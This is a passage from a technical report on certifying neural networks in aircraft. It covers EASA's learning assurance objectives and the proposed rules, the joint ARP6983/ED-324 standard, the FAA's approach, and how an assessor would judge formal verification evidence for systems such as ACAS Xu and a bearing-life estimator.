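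The central idea is learning assurance, the planned steps that give confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA extends this to a W by adding a second V for collecting data, training the network and checking it.

Several numbered objectives bear directly on verification:

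- **Operational design domain (DA-03).** The applicant must list the parameters that make up the ODD of the network and its data processing, and link them to the matching conditions for the whole system.
- **Data coverage (DM-07 and DM-08).** The data must be correct, complete and representative of the ODD. One suggested check is to divide the range of every parameter into intervals, which cuts the ODD into boxes, and count the data in each box.
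- **Generalisation (LM-04).** The applicant must give "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it.
- **Deployment (LM-06).** The applicant must show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer does not make its behaviour worse.

Counting boxes is practical for ACAS Xu. Dividing each of a network's five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes, and the 2.66 million labelled inputs that Gopinath and colleagues used would average 27 per box, though some boxes could still be empty. For a camera system whose ODD has 12 parameters, such as sun angle, rain and runway wear, the same division gives a trillion boxes, more than any data set could fill.

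Generalisation bounds are statistical and hold only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old. A proof over an input region needs no such assumption, so it would hold even if dangerous encounters became more common. EASA also expects networks to be robust to small changes in their inputs and to abnormal conditions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods as one acceptable way to meet its objectives, alongside run-time monitors and automatically generated tests. Applicants may therefore offer a proof, but EASA does not require one.

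EASA will initially accept networks only at level C or below. That would exclude a network doing the job of TCAS II on an airliner, because manufacturers usually develop TCAS II software to level B. It would also exclude the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues propose, which is level A. The limit applies even if the network is only a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level. This is hard to reconcile with run-time assurance, in which monitors and a fallback are supposed to make up for an unproved network.

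On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 for comment. EASA (2026) describes it as adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (systems built on explicit logic and knowledge) and Level 3, in which people may be absent during the operation. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still called it a proposed issue in September. The ACAS Xu networks don't depend on the new material about reinforcement learning. Their scores come from a reward-based model, but the networks learned by copying a finished table. This counts as supervised learning, which Issue 02 already covers.

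### EASA's proposed rules

A concept paper has no legal force, so EASA is also writing rules. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires aviation law to take account of its requirements for high-risk AI. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to define an operational domain for each AI system and show that the training, validation and test data accurately represent that domain. They would also have to check robustness and monitor performance in service. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and forbids learning during operation, so any update to a network would go through a controlled change process. This suits formal verification,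 because changing a network's weights in flight would invalidate the proof.

The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. Until then, the specifications have no defined role in aircraft approval.

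Certification projects are going ahead before these rules are in place. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals under special conditions by the end of that year. Guillaume Soudain, the head of EASA's AI programme, said that an AI system for detecting traffic could be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

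### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

The joint committee is also writing a standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, to fill the gap it identified. It would sit between ARP4754 and DO-178C and cover requirements for the network, data, training, checking and transfer to aircraft hardware.

The standard is not out yet. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, but it was still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the working group next meets on 7 December. A companion report with worked use cases has been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without official examples.

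The standard's first issue covers only networks trained offline by supervised learning and then frozen. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second issue. Applicants must first carry out a hazard assessment, and if the result is level A or B, they can't use the standard. The committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

Even after publication, ED-324 would become an accepted route to approval only if the FAA and EASA each recognised it in their own guidance, as they did with DO-178C. EASA's main worry is that the standard will arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA objects that it concentrates on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished network.

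### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles rather than detailed rules. Applicants should use the existing process wherever it works and start with low-risk functions. They should also treat "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, separately from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The people who design the system remain responsible for it. Where the existing process does not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for that project and record it in an issue paper.

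Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe this process for a Collins function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces a slower algorithm, much as the ACAS Xu networks replace a large table. Collins chose the function because it is only level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The company submitted the network's design, its ODD, a description of its data and training, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence. This is a precedent for certifying a network, but level D requires the least evidence of any level that has requirements, so we can infer little from it about how the FAA would judge a network that can cause a collision.

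At meetings with industry the FAA has listed six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for the finished network:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data |
| Behaviour | outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | a statistical estimate of the error in use |
| Confidence | a statistical measure of how good an output is |
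| Sensitivity | how much the output changes when an input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | whether the data cover all valid input values |

A robustness proof is direct evidence about sensitivity. The definition of behaviour is less helpful because it classes everything the network does inside its ODD as intended. A wrong turn there would count only as an error, and most of the measures of error are averages, which the rarest collisions that Bak and Tran found would barely affect. Proofs could fill this gap if applicants added properties like the ten for ACAS Xu to their requirements.

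European regulators began with general objectives and the FAA with individual cases, but EASA also handles current projects one at a time, and both accept only frozen networks in less critical roles. They differ more in the evidence they look for. The FAA prefers to evaluate the finished network, which favours formal verification, since that method examines the network itself. In Europe, a proof would be one piece of evidence among many, and the developer would still have to document the data and training.

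A manufacturer that wants approval from both the FAA and EASA may have to prepare two sets of evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear this could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft. In June 2026 the two regulators agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*), but this agreement does not set a common standard.

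### From the operational domain to the network's inputs

The verified region enters the approval process through the operational design domain (ODD). The car industry uses only this term, but EASA also defines an operational domain (OD), which is the set of conditions for the whole system, described in language that pilots can understand. EASA's ODD covers the conditions that the network and its data processing must handle, which need finer detail.

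Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, define the OD and ODD for PYCASX, an experimental system based on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. For each condition in a table of OD conditions, they decide whether it matters to the network, and whether it limits a physical value or affects how often different values occur. They then convert it into the terms the network uses. For example, the OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 ft, but the vertical network receives only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 ft/min, the largest difference that matters over the network's 40-second horizon is about 6,700 ft. The finished ODD also records the expected distribution of each value and the sensor that supplies it. Experts must then review it for errors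 and omissions.

The next table compares some of the OD's conditions with the proofs by Julian and Kochenderfer described earlier, which concern similar networks.

| Condition in the PYCASX operational domain | Where it enters a proof | What the earlier proofs covered |
|---|---|---|
| speeds from 0 to 600 knots (1,013 ft/s) | input range | horizontal: 200 and 185 ft/s only |
| intruder climbing or descending at up to 5,000 ft/min | input range | vertical: level intruders only |
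| intruder accelerating horizontally at up to 1.5 g | model of the aircraft's motion | turns of about 0.02 g |
| positions from GPS and ADS-B | error bounds | horizontal: failed with 5% position error |
| 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 19 within ten miles | number of intruders | one intruder |

The gaps show how much an applicant would have to add. They are not a criticism of either study, because Julian and Kochenderfer did not design their proofs for this OD. Only the first two rows concern the network's input ranges, so an applicant who compared just those ranges with the verified region would miss the other three.

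For the inputs themselves, the comparison is simple to state. Let f convert a real situation s into the correct network inputs, let εᵢ be the error bound on input i, and let R be the verified region. The proof covers the operational domain if

f(s) + e ∈ R for every s in the OD and every error e with |eᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

The verified region therefore has to extend beyond the OD. An intruder flying at the limit of 600 knots could appear to be flying at 620 knots if its ADS-B velocity is only as accurate as US rules require. Werner and colleagues also allow the ODD to be larger than the OD, but their reason is that training on a wider range of data can make a network more stable.

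Conditions missing from the OD need as much attention as those in it. Werner and colleagues adopt the convention that any unlisted condition is assumed not to affect the system, and someone must check that assumption. Their OD lists GPS as the source of positions but omits jamming and spoofing, which are now routine on some routes. An error bound based on normal GPS accuracy would seem complete but fail on those routes.

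If the proof doesn't cover the whole OD, the applicant can extend the proof, add a fallback or narrow the OD. Narrowing the OD looks easiest, but the crew must then not use the system outside it. That may be acceptable for taxiing by camera, because the crew can see that it is dark or raining and steer by hand. But the OD of a collision avoidance system includes the intruder's speed and manoeuvres, which the crew can't control, so an intruder flying faster than the declared limit would take the system outside its OD just when it is needed.

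## Judging a verified controller as certification evidence

When an applicant claims to have formally verified a network, the assessor must find out exactly what the tool proved and how much of the safety argument depends on it. The best-documented example in aviation is a joint study by EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. It examined a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. The network doesn't control the aircraft, but the study had to connect proofs about it to EASA's certification objectives, as the maker of a collision avoidance network would have to.

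### The ForMuLA study

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the study, which the partners published in April 2023 as *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The network estimates a bearing's remaining useful life from sensor measurements taken over time. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so they have time to question a strange result before acting on it.

Collins also released a version of the problem for the yearly verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it contains three convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at successive points in the data. They have 60,000 to 262,000 adjustable numbers and 400 to 800 inputs, compared with 13,305 and five for an ACAS Xu network. The test covers three kinds of property:

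| Property | What varies | What the estimate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 inputs, by 5% to 40% | change by no more than a set amount |
| Monotonicity | inputs shifted in one direction by 5% to 20% | move only in the expected direction |
| If-then | inputs within stated ranges | stay within an expected range |

A monotonicity property might require, for example, that stronger signs of wear never lengthen the estimated life.

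In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. An eighth tool, CORA, proved the same 45 but found none of the counterexamples. The test deliberately mixes mild and severe perturbations, so the 73% of instances that hold aren't a pass rate for the network. An applicant could raise the percentage by choosing milder perturbations. A more informative comparison is between the largest perturbation the network withstands at each point and the error of the real sensors.

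The robustness properties also leave most inputs fixed. The widest varies only 16 of at least 400 inputs, or at most 4%. If the data contained 20 readings from each sensor, a constant bias in one sensor would alter 20 inputs, more than any of these properties allows.

The requirements in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) apply to all inputs, but the tools could not check them efficiently in that form. The researchers therefore replaced each requirement with a set of local properties around points in the test data. They used abstract interpretation, which calculates an overestimate of the possible outputs, to try to prove the properties, and simulation to search for counterexamples. They left it to future work to calculate how closely the local properties approximate the original requirement. Until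 someone does, the 45 proofs are evidence only about the neighbourhoods of certain test points and do not prove the requirement itself.

### Which objectives a proof can support

EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. It asks applicants to demonstrate all three in its concept paper. Formal methods can also help check data quality when combined with statistical methods. EASA names scalability as the main obstacle and doesn't recommend any particular tool. It planned to use the findings in a larger research project, MLEAP. EASA lists the project's three test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, maintenance inspection by camera, and drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu.

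The assessor has to check what the applicant means by these words. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives the meanings in the draft of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard:

- **Generalisation** concerns new inputs that lie between the training points.
- **Stability** concerns small disturbances around the training points.
- **Robustness** concerns inputs near the edge of the ODD, similar to the abnormal inputs in conventional software tests.

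By these definitions, the competition's "robustness" properties are mostly evidence of stability. An applicant who submitted them as evidence of robustness might have tested nothing near the edge of the ODD.

In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat compared an early draft of EASA's objectives with the tools available at NASA. The draft asked for "requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour", and Brat matched this with a tool called Prophecy. Most verifiers start with a property to check, but Prophecy starts with a trained network, generates rules of the form "if the input meets condition σ, the output satisfies P", and then tries to prove them. An engineer can use these rules to see what the network has learned, but must still compare them with a requirement to show that the network meets it, because a rule can be true of the network and still describe dangerous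 behaviour.

### Does the region trace to a requirement?

The assessor can start by picking one limit in the property file and asking where it came from. In a good submission, each limit traces back to a written requirement, and someone who knows the aircraft has compared the two. For the bearing, the requirement might be that the estimate falls below 50 hours whenever vibration exceeds the level at which mechanics would replace the part. The vibration limit then comes from maintenance experience, and a counterexample would show that the network's estimate could lead mechanics to leave a worn bearing in service.

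A weak submission states that the network is robust to 5% changes at 1,000 test points but doesn't explain the 5%. The competition's script picks its points at random, which is suitable for comparing tools but doesn't tie the points to a requirement. Kirov and Rollini, in *Benchmark: Remaining Useful Life Predictor for Aircraft Equipment*, describe stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, meaning that these properties don't specify the right answer. A network that estimated 500 hours for every bearing would be perfectly stable and its estimate would never move in the wrong direction, so only the if-then properties could show that it was wrong.

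Cofer describes a case in which properties based on requirements were useful. Collins used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision avoidance network. As expected, the ownship always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance covered by the analysis. An engineer can immediately see why this failure matters, unlike most counterexamples to an arbitrary 5% tolerance.

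### Do the regions cover the operational domain?

EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). The most convincing evidence is a map that divides the whole ODD into parts and marks each as proved, violated or undecided. It should also include what the system does in the parts that are not proved. Damour and colleagues' hybrid design for ACAS Xu comes close, but only for one pair of speeds.

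A map of the verified input regions is more useful evidence than the number of proofs, because even the 42 proofs of property 3 cover almost none of each ACAS Xu network's input box.

No applicant could draw a complete map of the bearing estimator's input space. Dividing each of 400 inputs into ten intervals gives 10⁴⁰⁰ boxes, and a region that fixes even one input has zero volume. A candid applicant would present the proofs as a sample and use statistics to argue about the rest of the ODD. That argument requires test data that is independent of the training data. Brat warns that neighbouring video frames are so alike that training on some and testing on others makes a network's accuracy look too high. To avoid this, NASA assigned whole blocks of video to either training or testing and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. The equivalent for bearings would be to use all the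 data from any one bearing for either training or testing, but not both.

An applicant can also make the ODD smaller. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA that estimates a helicopter's weight during takeoff. It uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, each sampled 25 times. The paper allows the ODD to exclude combinations of values for which there are too few data or the network performs badly. This is reasonable if the excluded takeoffs are rare. If they include most takeoffs at high altitude, the applicant hasn't solved the problem, because crews will still make those takeoffs without a verified weight estimate.

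### Where do the error bounds come from?

The best source for error bounds is a record of the state estimator's output in service conditions, compared with a more accurate reference. The applicant should report how often and for how long errors exceed the bounds, and which faults the bounds exclude. A 95% accuracy figure from a data sheet isn't enough, nor is a multiple of σ chosen by convention.

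The assessor can test a bound by comparing how often errors exceed it with the failure rate that the function is allowed. Suppose a wrong advisory from a collision avoidance system would be hazardous, so that the limit is one failure in 10 million flight hours. Suppose also that the aircraft has one encounter every ten flight hours, and that a proof rules out any failure while all five inputs stay within 3σ of the truth. With independent errors that follow a bell curve, at least one input leaves those bounds in about 42% of 40-second encounters, as calculated earlier. The rate of hazardous failures is then

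encounters per hour × chance of leaving the bounds × chance that leaving them causes a hazardous failure

The first two factors give 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 encounters per flight hour in which the inputs leave the bounds, or one every 24 flight hours. That is 420,000 times the permitted rate of hazardous failures. To meet the limit, no more than one in 420,000 of these encounters may end in a hazardous failure, and the proof contains no information about that fraction. If errors lasted for the whole encounter, the 42% would fall to 1.3%, but the inputs would still leave the bounds 13,000 times as often as the limit allows failures.

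These ratios show that the proof can't support the claim without other evidence, though the aircraft may still be safe because leaving the bounds is usually harmless. Simulation could provide that evidence. About 1.3 million simulated encounters in which inputs leave the bounds, with no hazardous failure, would establish the one-in-420,000 figure with 95% confidence. Running that many is practical, but the simulator would have to reproduce large errors as often as they really occur. If errors follow a bell curve, about 98% of those beyond 3σ are within 4σ, so the simulation would mostly test slight excursions.

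The benefit of wider bounds depends on how the inputs are distributed. Bounds of 5.85σ would make the region to verify 28 times as large. If the inputs followed a bell curve, they would leave these bounds only about once in 10 million flight hours. But for the sensor considered earlier, whose errors have five times the usual standard deviation on one value in 100, inputs would still leave these bounds in 38% of encounters.

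Even at level C, the highest level EASA will initially accept for a neural network, inputs would leave the 3σ bounds at 4,200 times the allowed failure rate.

### Does the proof concern the code on board?

Valot and colleagues require the network on the aircraft's computer to give the same output as the trained one, bit for bit, and they test the software on two targets with different processors and compilers. If that requirement is met, anything proved about the trained network's computed outputs also holds on board. Showing that the two versions agree approximately on a few hundred inputs would be weaker evidence.

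Changing a network to suit the aircraft's computer can also invalidate an earlier proof. The weight estimator is a recurrent network, which reads the 25 samples in order and carries information from each to the next. The usual design contains exponential functions, which are slow to compute, and some of its internal values have no upper limit. The team replaced the functions that caused these problems with simple ones that clip values to a fixed range. The new design is faster and easier to bound, but a proof about the usual design would not apply to it because it computes a different function.

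They also limit the effect of rounding. If every input changes by the smallest step that the computer can represent, the estimate may change by less than a thousandth of its range. For a helicopter whose empty and maximum weights differ by 2,000 kg, that limit would be 2 kg.

The software stores the network's weights in a separate data file, so the applicant can retrain the network without changing the code or certifying it again. Retraining does invalidate the proofs, so an assessor should check that the applicant has redone them for the new weights.

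### Is the verifier qualified?

A good answer gives the exact version of the tool, the check it replaces and the matching qualification level, and limits the tool to the network types covered by its qualification tests. A proof certificate with a qualified checker would also work.

A verification tool's success in a competition doesn't replace qualification. NeuralSAT and nnenum both solved all 62 bearing instances correctly. Across the competition's whole main track, though, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, including missing counterexamples. Almost all of these errors came from a test with networks that classify sentences. The assessor therefore needs evidence of how the tool performs on the type of network used in the application.

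Agreement among seven tools on the same 62 verdicts is more persuasive than any one tool's record. But many of the tools calculate bounds in similar ways and read the same property files, so a mistake in a file would make them all check the wrong property.

### What happens outside the region?

The weight estimator signals that its estimate is invalid whenever its inputs leave the ODD. A separate network checks for unusual combinations of inputs, but it learns without labelled examples, and Valot and colleagues note that the joint standard doesn't yet cover this kind of learning. The applicant would have to agree with the regulator on other evidence for that network.

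A good answer also explains what the aircraft does with the signal. Operators currently calculate a helicopter's weight by adding pessimistic figures for its equipment, crew, fuel and load, and the system could return to that total when the estimate is invalid. For the bearing, maintenance staff could go back to replacing parts at fixed intervals. A collision avoidance system would have to switch at once to a fallback such as the lookup table.

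Crew monitoring is a poor safeguard unless the crew can recognise the problem and has time to act. Good test results outside the verified region are also inadequate, because they cover only a sample of the states that the applicant could not prove safe.

### Should proofs replace tests?

Engineers who want proofs to replace some testing of neural networks can cite DO-333, which already allows this for conventional software. Collins Aerospace (2019) told its engineers that formal methods could eliminate "some, but not all" testing. Its main reason was cost, since formal analysis finds defects earlier and automates tedious reviews that people do badly. The case for replacing tests with proofs is stronger for neural networks, because engineers learn almost nothing about a network from the usual measure of test coverage. If a verifier has proved that "clear of conflict" never ranks first in a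 region, more tests in that region can't find a violation unless the verifier or the deployed software is faulty.

Cofer argues that small networks could be approved even at level A, which is much more ambitious than EASA's initial limit. The network would have a few sensor inputs, each a single number with a known range. The applicant would have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, for example through formal methods or extremely dense testing. Cofer excludes camera networks, which are too complex to meet these objectives for now. The joint standard also covers formal methods, and part of an episode of EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* discusses their use in the standard.

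Others object that the main weakness is the specification. Valot and colleagues say no known formula relates the 14 flight parameters to the helicopter's weight, so they can't specify the right output for a given input. They can only set statistical requirements, such as an average error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. Brat found a similar gap in NASA's tool for writing formal requirements, which would need an extension to handle probabilities. If engineers could specify the right output for every input, they often wouldn't need to train a network.

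Statistical requirements also have a serious weakness, because a low average error can include large errors on some takeoffs. An average of 3%, for example, could mean errors of 2% on 95 takeoffs in 100 and 22% on the other five. Valot and colleagues also require 99% confidence that the average in service will be within 5% of the average in testing. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 1,500 independent takeoffs would be enough to meet this requirement, but we still wouldn't know how large the worst error could be. A proof that the estimate never falls below some safe minimum in heavy-load conditions would add useful information, if engineers could define those conditions in terms of the 14 parameters.

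The specification objection is weakest where a trusted reference exists. For ACAS Xu, a verifier can compare the network with the lookup table throughout the input range. Christensen and colleagues note that formal verification has mostly guaranteed selected properties rather than complete agreement with the table. Someone would still have to establish that the table is safe, even if the network matched it completely.

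Proofs can replace tests that look for violations of a stated property inside a verified region, but simulations of whole encounters and flight tests are still needed because they can reveal a requirement that nobody thought to write. An interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that engineers should verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. Those effects appear only when the network runs together with its sensors, its fallback and the aircraft.

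### Functions under review by 2026

The neural network cockpit function closest to approval in the published record appears to be a camera system that detects other aircraft. The Swiss company Daedalean developed the network and is working with the US manufacturer Avidyne to certify the product, PilotEye. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* describes it as an aid for a single pilot in a light aircraft. The pilot remains responsible for avoiding traffic, so if the system misses an aircraft, the pilot gets no warning from it, but the error does not cause a manoeuvre.

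The expected approval date for Daedalean's system has slipped. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that the company expected approval by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri (2025) at the Paris Airshow in mid-2025 that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. The head of EASA's AI programme later suggested that a traffic detection system, probably Daedalean's, could be certified early in 2026. None of these accounts reports a completed approval.

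More is public about the preparation than about the evidence for the product itself. Daedalean lists two joint reports with EASA, totalling over 200 pages, on adapting design assurance to machine learning, and a 140-page FAA report on landing guidance from a neural network. In April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued its equivalent, a certification review item. Both documents set out how an applicant can show that a new feature complies, a step that comes before any finding that the product complies.

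Collins's cruising-altitude function has reached a similar stage in the United States, with an approved FAA issue paper. The evidence Collins submitted doesn't include a formal proof, which is unsurprising for a level D function.

The helicopter weight estimator comes from a development study, and its level C is the team's own assumption. If Airbus Helicopters applied for approval at level C, the application would test EASA's process at the highest level it initially allows for a neural network. The study's evidence is mainly statistical, but it also includes the bit-for-bit match and limits on the network's internal values.
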